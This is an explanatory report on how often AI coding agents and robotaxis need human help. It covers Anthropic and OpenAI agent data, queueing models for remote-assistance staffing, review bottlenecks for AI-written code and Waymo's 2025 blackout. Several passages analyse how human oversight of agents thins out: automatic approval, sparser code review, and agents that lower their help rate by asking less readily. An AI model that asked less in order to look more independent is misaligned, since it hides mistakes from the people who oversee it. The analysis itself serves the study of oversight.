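AI developers have been more open than the robotaxi companies about how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest such study, covering use of the company's Claude models from late 2025 to early 2026. The study followed whole sessions in Claude Code, recording when the agent stopped and when the user interrupted it. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Each call is one use of a tool, such as a file editor, and the study could see these calls only individually, not as whole sessions.

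To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the sessions. Instead, a Claude model classified how complex each task was, why the agent had stopped, and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked these classifications against internal data where they could, but a Claude model was still in effect grading other Claude models' work, and its errors could affect any result that depends on them.

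In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and the gap grew with complexity. This suggests that the agent has some ability to recognize when a task is too hard for it. Anthropic cautioned that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features affect how often it stops. Unlike the experiments with shortened bug reports, usage data can't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

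The reasons for stopping give a fuller picture of what agents need from people.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
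| To get credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague request, the kind of question most of the experiments tested. Another 33% were for test results, diagnostic information, credentials or access. In those cases the next step may have been clear, and the agent needed the user to run or unlock something. A robotaxi company would send a field worker for that kind of job.

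In the 32% of interruptions that supplied missing context or corrections, the user noticed a problem before the agent asked about it. The agent probably should have asked for help in some of these cases. Waymo could not collect a similar figure from its responders, because they see nothing until a car sends a request.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

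Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable, but the experienced users were not typical. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses a coding agent that much and the harder tasks they give it.

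Human involvement per action also fell as tasks got harder. On the public interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a human in some way, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The agent asks more questions on hard tasks, but those tasks also contain many more actions, and users generally don't want to approve every one.

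How often agents ask for approval depends heavily on the product. Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, has a mode in which a separate classifier reviews risky-looking actions. Most actions skip this review because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sealed-off test environment. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and it first sends the agent an explanation of the problem so that the agent can try a safer way, which it can often find. According to the company, only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. Users who switch to such a mode may see far fewer requests even though the underlying model is no better at programming.

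OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier estimated how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI describes the interventions as human steering, so they include cases in which the researcher stepped in without being asked. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have failed because nobody intervened.

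OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 9%, because OpenAI's is a share of tasks lasting hours, while Anthropic's is a share of turns, half of which lasted less than about 45 seconds. If each turn in a 20-turn session had an independent 9% chance of interruption, the session would have an 85% chance of at least one.

### Why longer tasks need more help

The same arithmetic applies to any system that works in many steps. If each step has a chance q of producing a help request, independent of the other steps, a task of n steps produces n × q requests on average and has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of producing at least one. With a 1% chance per step, a 100-step task produces one request on average and has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

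| Steps in the task | Chance of a request, at 1% per step | Chance of a request, at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

An agent that becomes ten times less likely to ask at each step, but takes on tasks ten times as long, still asks for help as often per task on average. If its tasks grow faster than its help rate per step falls, it needs more help per task. For example, an agent might go from 20-step tasks with a 2% chance of asking at each step to 200-step tasks with a 0.5% chance. Its rate per step has fallen by three quarters, but its average number of requests per task has risen from 0.4 to 1, and about 63% of its tasks now need a person if the chance of asking is independent at each step. A company that reported only the rate per step could say that its agent had become much more independent, while users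 would notice that it interrupted more of their tasks.

Robotaxis largely avoid this problem because their trips stay about the same length, so as the cars improve, requests per trip fall along with requests per mile. Long-distance trucks are more like agents. If a vehicle averaged one request every 500 miles, a ten-mile taxi ride would have a 2% chance of needing help, but a 500-mile freight run would have a 63% chance.

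The same method turns OpenAI's figure into a rate. If interventions are equally likely at any point in the work and half the tasks have at least one, the average is 0.69 per task. For tasks that would take a person about six hours, that is roughly one intervention for every nine hours of human work. More than half of OpenAI's tasks had one, so on these assumptions the true rate was at least that high. At the same rate, a task that would take a person a 40-hour week would have a 99% chance of needing an intervention. An agent that completed half of such tasks alone would need about one seventh as many interventions per hour of human work.

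These calculations assume that requests are independent, but they often aren't. An agent with poor instructions may ask five questions in a row, while one with complete instructions asks none. Suppose one task in ten produces ten requests and the other nine produce none. Tasks of 100 steps would still average one request each, or 1% per step, but only 10% of them would need a person. Users would be much better off than with one question in most tasks, because they could leave nine tasks in ten alone. A published help rate is therefore more useful if it includes both the average and the share of tasks that needed no help.

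How often a person has to step in also depends on how many tasks they run at once. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Someone who moved from one session to two at once would have gone from 5.4 interventions to 6.6 over the same period of work. Concurrent use has become more common at OpenAI, where the research organisation's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour by mid-August 2026.

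### What a falling help rate means

A system's help rate can fall because it has become more competent, because it asks less readily, or because it meets fewer hard situations. Suppose a system meets 1,000 situations a week, of which 100 are hard. When it acts alone, it makes a mistake in 20% of hard situations and 0.1% of easy ones. It asks for help with 80 of the hard situations, which the responders always handle correctly. Each week it makes about four mistakes in the 20 hard situations it handles alone and about one in the easy ones. The table shows what happens if its requests fall by half for each of the three reasons.

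| What changed | Hard situations | Requests | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| The system learned to handle half of the hard situations | 50 | 40 | 3 |
| The system asks less readily | 100 | 40 | 13 |
| The operator replaced half of the hard situations with easy ones | 50 | 40 | 3 |

All three changes halve the number of requests. If someone finds the mistakes, counting them identifies the system that asks less readily. But the count can't distinguish learning from avoidance, because their rows are identical. To tell them apart, the operator has to test the old and new versions on the same situations, for example by replaying recorded drives or rerunning a fixed set of tasks.

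Waymo attributes its falling request rate to a better ADS, which is plausible given how Motional's mix of requests changed after it improved its lane changes. But even with the same software, requests per mile would fall if a company added long motorway trips, where cars meet fewer double-parked trucks per mile than in a city centre. A fall on the same streets at the same hours would be better evidence of improvement, and Waymo has those figures.

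Companies also choose the threshold for asking, and Cruise chose to ask often. Vogt wrote that remote assistance, at 2 to 4% of driving time, was already low enough that reducing it much further would bring little financial benefit, especially since human review was useful in some situations. Under the cost rule, this makes sense if asking is a small burden and a mistake could do serious harm. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, goes further and argues that a car must ask for help whenever the risk calls for it, even if that makes its efficiency figures look worse. A company whose help rate rises slightly could therefore be making its cars safer.

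Anthropic's staff data are the best published evidence that interventions fall because agents become more competent. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled in the same months that interventions per session fell, and success would more likely have fallen if the agent had simply stopped asking. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while interventions are averaged over all sessions. Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the staff, who work for the company that makes the agent, were probably also learning to use it better.

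The behaviour of ordinary users is harder to interpret, because changes in the length of Claude Code's turns don't necessarily reflect changes in its ability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps at each release. Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which the company suggests may be due to an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

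Automatic approval is the clearest case of a change in threshold. When a user switches it on, approval requests can immediately fall to zero, while the agent remains just as likely to make a mistake. The rise in interruptions suggests that users may compensate by watching more closely, which takes time that a help rate counting only requests would leave out. Robotaxi companies could lower their help rate in the same way by moving staff from answering requests to monitoring the cars.

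A competent system can look dependent because it is given harder work. OpenAI's researchers now give their agents longer and more complex tasks than they did in January, and the agents' success rates have generally risen at each level of difficulty. If people still intervene in more than half of the longer tasks, that may partly be because they have only recently been willing to delegate such work. A fair comparison would measure how often people intervene in tasks of the same length over time, as OpenAI does for success rates.

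A help rate also leaves out the requests a system never sent. Cruise declined to tell CNBC whether its car had called for remote help during the October 2023 crash. Koopman points out that the car did not wait for help before it began to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told CNBC she wanted to know whether a human had received any notice. If the car had stayed where it was and asked for help, Cruise's statistics would have recorded one more session.

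## How many people are needed to answer, and how long the wait is

A company that knows its help rate still has to decide how many responders to put on duty. On an ordinary day, requests arrive independently, because a van blocking one car doesn't affect whether another car meets strange cones across town. Telephone companies had the same problem with calls and operators a century ago, and their calculations apply almost unchanged, except in a surge, when requests are no longer independent.

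### From requests to responders

The work that arrives in an hour is the number of requests multiplied by the time each answer takes. Dividing it by the share of time that responders should be busy gives the number of people to put on duty:

responders = requests per hour × hours per answer ÷ share of time busy

Suppose a fleet sends 480 requests an hour that people have to answer, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes four hours of work every hour, so four people could keep up only if they never paused. If the company wants them busy 80% of the time, it needs five.

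The formula counts only the people on duty at one time, and a company has to employ many more. At May Mobility, staff work 6 hours 55 minutes of each 7-hour-45-minute shift and have breaks for the rest. Filling Waymo's 70 posts around the clock with people on 40-hour weeks would take about 300 employees, before allowing for holidays and training.

The same formula gives the number of cars one responder can support. A car that needs two 30-second answers an hour uses one minute of a responder's time each hour, so a responder who is busy 80% of the time can support 48 cars. Cruise's figures from 2023 allow a rough check. Its cars spent 2 to 4% of their driving time in help sessions, and it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so its assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. The true share was probably lower, since many sessions ended before anyone looked at them.

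### Why requests wait when staff have time to spare

If five responders are each busy 80% of the time, one is free on average. But requests bunch together by chance, so some arrive when all five are busy. In 1917, Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen telephone company, worked out a formula for how often this happens, which engineers call Erlang C.

Let R be the number of responders, s the average time per answer, and a the workload, which is requests per hour multiplied by hours per answer. Then:

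X = (aᴿ / R!) × R / (R − a)

chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴿ⁻¹/(R − 1)! + X)

average wait = chance of waiting × s / (R − a)

Each term in the sum is the relative likelihood that a particular number of requests, from 0 to R − 1, is in progress. X is the relative likelihood that all the responders are busy, however long the queue. The chance of waiting is therefore X divided by the total of X and the sum.

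With five responders and a workload of 4, the terms for zero to four requests are 1, 4, 8, 10.7 and 10.7, which add up to 34.3. X is 8.53 × 5 / (5 − 4), or 42.7. The chance of waiting is 42.7 / (34.3 + 42.7), or 55%, and the average wait over all requests is 0.55 × 30 / (5 − 4), or about 17 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes, with 30-second answers and every responder busy 80% of the time.

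| Responders | Requests per hour | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 480 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 960 | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 20 | 1,920 | 26% | 2 seconds |
| 70 | 6,720 | 5% | 0.1 seconds |

People are equally busy at every pool size in the table, but the wait almost disappears as the pool grows because somebody in a large pool is nearly always about to finish. A company with two separate teams of five could cut its average wait from 17 seconds to 6 by having them share one queue.

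In a small pool, a little extra work also makes waits much longer. If requests to the team of five rise from 480 an hour to 540, its members are busy 90% of the time and the average wait grows from 17 seconds to 46. At 100%, the queue would grow without limit.

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive at a steady average rate, that the length of answers varies a good deal, and that no request is withdrawn before it is answered. Waymo's cars do withdraw requests when they resolve a question alone, so their queues should be shorter than the table suggests. But Waymo's 70 responders are not a single pool, because each can answer only the types of request they have passed a test on. This certification improves the answers but lengthens the wait. If the company split the responders into seven separate groups of ten, the average wait would go from 0.1 seconds back to 6.

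Because of this effect, a company doesn't need to double its staff when its requests double. A common rule of thumb is to add spare responders in proportion to the square root of the workload. A workload of 4 might then get 6 responders, 50% more than the minimum, while a workload of 100 would get 110, only 10% more. The chance of waiting would be similar (28% and 24%).

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) found the same pattern in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, which models remote support for driverless cars. They set a strict target of a 0.1% chance that the work in hand would exceed what the staff could handle. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover about 2.1 times as many miles a year as those in Minneapolis, but in the model, Los Angeles needed only about 1.8 times as many staff. Its staff would also be busy 84% of the time, compared with 75% in Minneapolis.

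Their absolute staffing numbers are much less reliable. Daw and colleagues took their request rates from California's reports on test vehicles for 2018, in which Cruise recorded one disengagement, a failure of the automated driving, every 5,205 miles. Cruise's later figure was one help session every four to five miles, which is about a thousand times as frequent. Disengagement reports miss most of the work that responders do, because a car that only needs a lane confirmed has not failed.

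### The ratios on record

Waymo's figures for February 2026 come to one responder on duty for every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles. But some of those cars are always charging, being cleaned or waiting. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 mph, roughly 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per responder, which is much closer to Cruise's 15 to 20.

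That count appears to be the latest Waymo has published, although the service has grown since. IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, put Waymo at more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities in March. At February's ratio of staff to vehicles, the fleet of 3,800 that Jalopnik later reported would need 89 people on duty. The real number could well be lower, because a larger team needs proportionally fewer spare people and McNamara expects requests per mile to keep falling.

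The Chinese company Pony.ai had one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year, according to the website Human Progress. Chinese regulators had earlier required about one for every three vehicles, partly for traffic safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, so the required ratio shows little about how much help the cars needed.

The ratio of cars to staff also depends on whether staff answer requests or watch vehicles. A responder at Waymo gives no attention to a car until it asks for help, so each responder can cover more cars as long as requests become rarer. Someone who monitors 30 cars has to divide their attention among all of them even when nothing happens. *What Is Worse than a Back Seat Driver?*, which discusses proposals for one operator to supervise more than 30 vehicles, warns that divided attention increases mental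 workload and slows intervention. Those concerns apply mainly to monitoring and remote driving, but they would also apply to remote assistance if responders were expected to notice problems that the cars had missed.

A company can also cut the number of requests instead of adding staff. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) studied automated cars merging onto a highway, with a remote supervisor who took control only if a collision was possible within the next few seconds. When automated cars already on the highway made room for the merging car, the supervision needed fell by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors needed per car also fell as automated cars became more common, because more of them could cooperate. The model is idealised, with single-lane roads, and it concerns remote driving. Still, the result suggests that a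 fleet whose vehicles help each other could need far fewer people.

### Delay on the line and staff abroad

When asked about wait times, companies often give the latency, which is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the responder. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility gives 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro "a few hundred". Latency is only a small part of response time, which also includes the car's wait in the queue and the time the responder takes to look at the scene and enter a reply.

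In the example with five responders, the average response time is about 47 seconds: 17 seconds in the queue, 30 seconds for the answer and 0.3 seconds for the two transmissions. Moving the responders to the Philippines would add 0.2 seconds, while merging them with another team of five would save more than 10 seconds. For questions about lanes and cones, response time therefore depends far more on how many people are in the pool than on where they are. Distance has little effect even on latency, since Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay.

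Remote driving is different because the car keeps moving while the video is being sent. At 35 mph, a car covers about 13 feet in 250 milliseconds. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) reviews experiments in which steady delays of up to 170 or 300 milliseconds made little difference to remote drivers, while longer ones made their driving worse. Variation in the delay can do more harm than its length. In one experiment the paper cites, replacing a fluctuating delay that averaged 97 milliseconds with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds halved driving errors. Goodall notes that adding delay in this way could be disastrous in a sudden emergency.

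Goodall anticipated that a licensed driver in India might look after five taxis in the United States. When he wrote, five states had laws that addressed remote operation, and only Florida required the remote operator to be in the United States and hold an American licence. Florida's law covered people who "engage" or "monitor" a vehicle, and Waymo's responders, as the company describes them, do neither.

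Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Waymo reported using staff abroad, in the Philippines, to support vehicles on American roads. Outside contractors oversee these staff under Waymo's direct supervision, and applicants need upper-intermediate English. Waymo says it uses them to provide round-the-clock service and redundancy, since work moves automatically to another centre if one fails. The time difference also helps, because night in the United States is daytime in the Philippines. Lower wages are an obvious further reason, though McNamara does not mention them in the letter.

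Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, citing differences between companies in location, qualifications and latency. On the evidence here, latency is the weakest of these reasons for keeping remote assistants in the country. Qualifications are a stronger reason, because assistants' knowledge of local road rules affects the answers they give.

### One user and no pool

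An AI agent usually sends its questions to one person, so the first row of the pool-size table applies. If that person is busy 80% of the time, a 30-second question waits two minutes on average. Agents' questions often take longer to answer, and the wait grows in proportion. If the manager who ordered chairs needs ten minutes for each question and is 80% busy with other questions of that length, the next one waits 40 minutes on average. If the manager is only 50% busy, the average wait is still ten minutes.

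Those figures assume that the manager is at work. If an agent runs day and night and asks for help at a random hour, a user who works 40 hours a week has a 76% chance of being off duty.

Sharing the questions among colleagues would shorten the queue, but a colleague would first have to read the history of the chair order and still wouldn't know the moving dates. If the reading raised the time per answer from ten minutes to twenty, the company would need twice as many people to answer the same number of questions.

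A company could still put some approvals in a shared queue, such as the request to delete old login sessions. Many firms handle code review this way, with a colleague checking each change before it goes into the product.

### One person and several agents

Hickert and colleagues mention the robotics term "fan-out", the number of robots one person can control effectively. The same idea applies to agents, since many users now run several at once.

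Suppose each agent works alone for 30 minutes on average, then stops and needs the user for five minutes to answer a question or check a result. Each cycle takes 35 minutes, so with perfect timing the user could keep 35 / 5, or seven, agents going.

When switching to an agent, the user also has to recall its task and read what it has done, which took three and a half minutes in the chair example. If switching takes three minutes, each visit lasts eight minutes, and the maximum falls to 38 / 8, or fewer than five agents.

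In practice, timing is uneven, so agents sometimes stop at the same time and have to wait. The table assumes that working times and visit lengths vary randomly around those averages. Unlike Erlang C, this calculation assumes that a stopped agent sends no new requests.

| Agents | Visits per hour, no switching cost | Visits per hour, 3 minutes to switch | User's time taken, with switching | Average wait for the user, with switching |
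|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 21% | None |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 40% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 71% | 7 minutes |
| 6 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 98% | 28 minutes |

Output more than triples when a user goes from one agent to four. Going from four to eight adds only about a third and leaves the user no time for other work. If each visit takes eight minutes, a user can complete at most 7.5 visits an hour, however many agents they run. Faster agents don't raise that limit, because they only reach the user sooner. The limit on output rises if agents do more between visits or if each visit takes less time.

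Shortening the visits is risky because an easy way to do it is to stop reading carefully. The temptation to do that is strongest with eight agents, when a line of them is always waiting.

### Review as the limit on what agents produce

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

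The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then AI was involved in writing about 90% of its pull requests. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Under the staffing formula, there are only a few ways to absorb that much extra work, and the company used all of them. It found more reviewers, though not nearly enough. Reviews took longer, and AI-written changes needed about 20% more time between the first human review and approval than comparable ones. Automated tools took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests they checked rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from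 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment.

The share of pull requests with a commented review fell to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number of commented reviews therefore rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. So careful review grew with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with the number of pull requests, and the number of pull requests without a commented review roughly quadrupled.

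He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature, though this is only a rough sign that the change worked. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers worked well. But these measures would miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target that rewarded volume.

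Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with one. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably those who run many agents, the share reviewed by humans fell below 30%. But that group's share was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these contributors are.

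*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about two thirds of the pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Most joint pull requests were closed with no explicit review, and those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers spent their limited time on the riskiest changes.

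He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as they plan output, set targets for how much code humans review and how closely, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Zoox does a simple version of this by tracking how busy its remote staff are in real time, and it can make fewer robotaxis available if they are too busy. A software company could likewise limit how many agents each person runs. In the example above, a limit of four would leave over a quarter of the user's time free, and a stopped agent would wait about seven minutes for an answer.

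## When many systems ask at once

The waiting times calculated so far assume that cars run into trouble independently of one another. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and hundreds of Waymo cars met the same problem within a few hours.

### How the evening went

Waymo at first told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services, that the number of stalled cars and the blackout timeline were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. That was on 9 January 2026. Three weeks later, Waymo gave the commission the main figures in a filing. The table combines that filing with text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained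 and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reprinted.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 PM | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 PM | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 PM | Requests for help rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
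| 5:46 PM | Lurie writes that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking or recalling its cars |
| 8:24 PM | The co-chief executive writes that all the locations Lurie reported are clear |
| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still out |

Cars overwhelmed Waymo's staff with simple requests to confirm that they could cross at dark signals. A car keeps driving while it waits for answers to many other questions, but it stays stopped at a dark signal until the answer comes, so delays left cars standing in traffic.

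Waymo did not explain why the trouble began around 5 PM, five hours after the first signals failed. Darkness was falling, which may have made the signals harder to judge, and traffic was getting worse. The company had several hours' notice that signals were out, and it took nearly an hour to suspend rides once requests surged.

### 1,593 stops, not 1,500 cars

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Together they had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

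Many accounts overstate how many cars stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. Both appear to have counted stops as cars. At most 829 cars could have stalled, and the average was 1.9 stops per car.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the remaining cars, some of which had already parked out of the way. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED there were 62 retrievals, while SFCTA counted at least 63. Both counts are consistent with the 96% figure.

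Waymo also pointed out that the 1,593 included stops with other causes, such as a congested merge, another driver's erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead. It added that nobody can be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop. Both points are reasonable, but Waymo gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many stops to subtract.

The fleet handled dark signals better than the videos of stranded cars suggest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. Even if all 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had happened at dark signals, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a long wait. Together, though, those stops kept cars standing still for at least 53 hours.

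### What the city saw

The harm depended on where the cars stopped. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves.

Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask it to move a car, but that evening the phone line was overloaded too. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

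That wait was probably not typical. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, put the total wait for the 31 calls at nearly three hours, an average of about six minutes. That is still a long time for a dispatcher who is trying to get a fire engine past a parked car. The blackout had caused both the backlog of cars waiting for help and the backlog of calls about them.

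Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, admitted that the company had not done this well and promised an open line for large events. Koopman told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

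### Why the queue levels off

Erlang's formula does not suit an evening like this because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many cars are already waiting. But a fleet has a fixed number of cars, and a car waiting at one dark signal cannot reach the next one and send another request. The queue therefore stops growing once enough cars are waiting that new requests arrive no faster than responders can answer them.

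Suppose that all 829 cars are in the blackout at once, and each drives for two minutes on average before needing help. Suppose also that 70 responders, the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026, handle only these requests and take 30 seconds per answer. The driving time and the answer time are invented, and so is the assumption that every car and responder takes part.

Seventy responders can give at most 140 answers a minute. If 829 cars share those answers, each car gets one every 5.9 minutes, or 355 seconds. The car spends 120 of those seconds driving and 30 receiving its answer, so it spends the other 205 waiting in the queue. In general:

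average wait = N × s / R − d − s

Here N is the number of cars, s the time per answer, R the number of responders and d the driving time between requests. If the result is negative, the responders can keep up and no lasting queue forms. Only the driving time changes in the table.

| Driving time between requests | Responders busy | Average wait in the queue | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
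| 10 minutes | 40 | Almost none | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 70 | 25 seconds | 129 |
| 4 minutes | 70 | 85 seconds | 269 |
| 3 minutes | 70 | 145 seconds | 409 |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 205 seconds | 549 |

When the cars ask for help every ten minutes, the responders have plenty of spare time. They reach their limit when the cars ask about every five and a half minutes, and from then on each minute less of driving between requests adds a minute to the wait. A fleet can therefore operate for several hours in a growing blackout without visible trouble and then jam quickly, which resembles what happened between noon and 5 PM.

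The real evening was much milder than the scenario in the last row. With that row's inputs, nearly every request would lead to a stop of about four minutes, and the cars would reach 1,593 long stops in under 12 minutes rather than 11 hours. In reality, cars crossed many dark signals without asking, and they were not all on the road at the same time.

Even if all 1,593 long stops fell in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended rides, and each needed one 30-second answer, fifteen responders could have given all of those answers. So the cars must have asked many more questions than there were logged long stops, or answers must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or only a small part of the staff must have been available for this type of request. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the response times for that evening, either of which would narrow down the explanation.

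City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked whether the real weakness was that some responders work in the Philippines. Waymo's director of product management said their location had made no difference, which is plausible when requests wait minutes in the queue.

### Requests that arrive in groups

Scheduling staff by city and time of day, as Waymo does, works well when requests are independent, because their ups and downs largely cancel out in a big fleet. Requests with a common cause can arrive together, even if the hourly average stays the same.

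The earlier team of five answers 480 requests an hour with an average wait of 17 seconds. If the same requests arrived in 12 groups of 40, the average wait would be at least 105 seconds. A group like this might form if a parade closed a street that 40 cars were about to use. At 30 seconds per request, five people need eight rounds to answer all 40, so the first five cars do not wait and the last five wait three and a half minutes. The average is longer still if a second group arrives before the team has finished the first. The team is busy 80% of the time in both cases. To answer a whole group immediately, the company would need 40 people, who would be busy only 10% of the time.

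Daw and colleagues designed their staffing model for groups of this kind, which queueing theorists call batch arrivals. Their groups came mainly from a proposed technique in which a computer simulates several possible futures for a car approaching an uncertain spot and sends each one to a different remote operator, though they also mention cars that travel close together. They show that when requests arrive in groups, the chance that all the staff are busy differs from the chance that a new arrival overloads them. A centre could have somebody free nearly all the time and still leave most of each group waiting.

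The square-root rule for spare staff also needs correcting when requests arrive in groups. If groups of b requests arrive at random times, the number of busy responders varies more widely, by a factor of about √((b + 1) / 2), which is about 5 for groups of 50. A workload of 100 that needed 10 spare responders when requests came singly would then need about 50.

Even this correction doesn't cover a blackout, when the same cars keep asking for help for hours. In the model with two minutes of driving between requests, Waymo would need at least 166 responders to prevent a lasting queue. Filling the extra 96 posts around the clock would take about 400 more employees, nearly all of them idle on an ordinary day. The surge would also affect cars outside San Francisco. The shared pool of responders normally keeps waits short, but it would put a car in Phoenix in the same queue unless the dispatch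 software gave it priority.

Missy Cummings called on regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). On-call staff would cost much less than 96 permanent posts, but they need time to log in. Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo had improved its staffing for large incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

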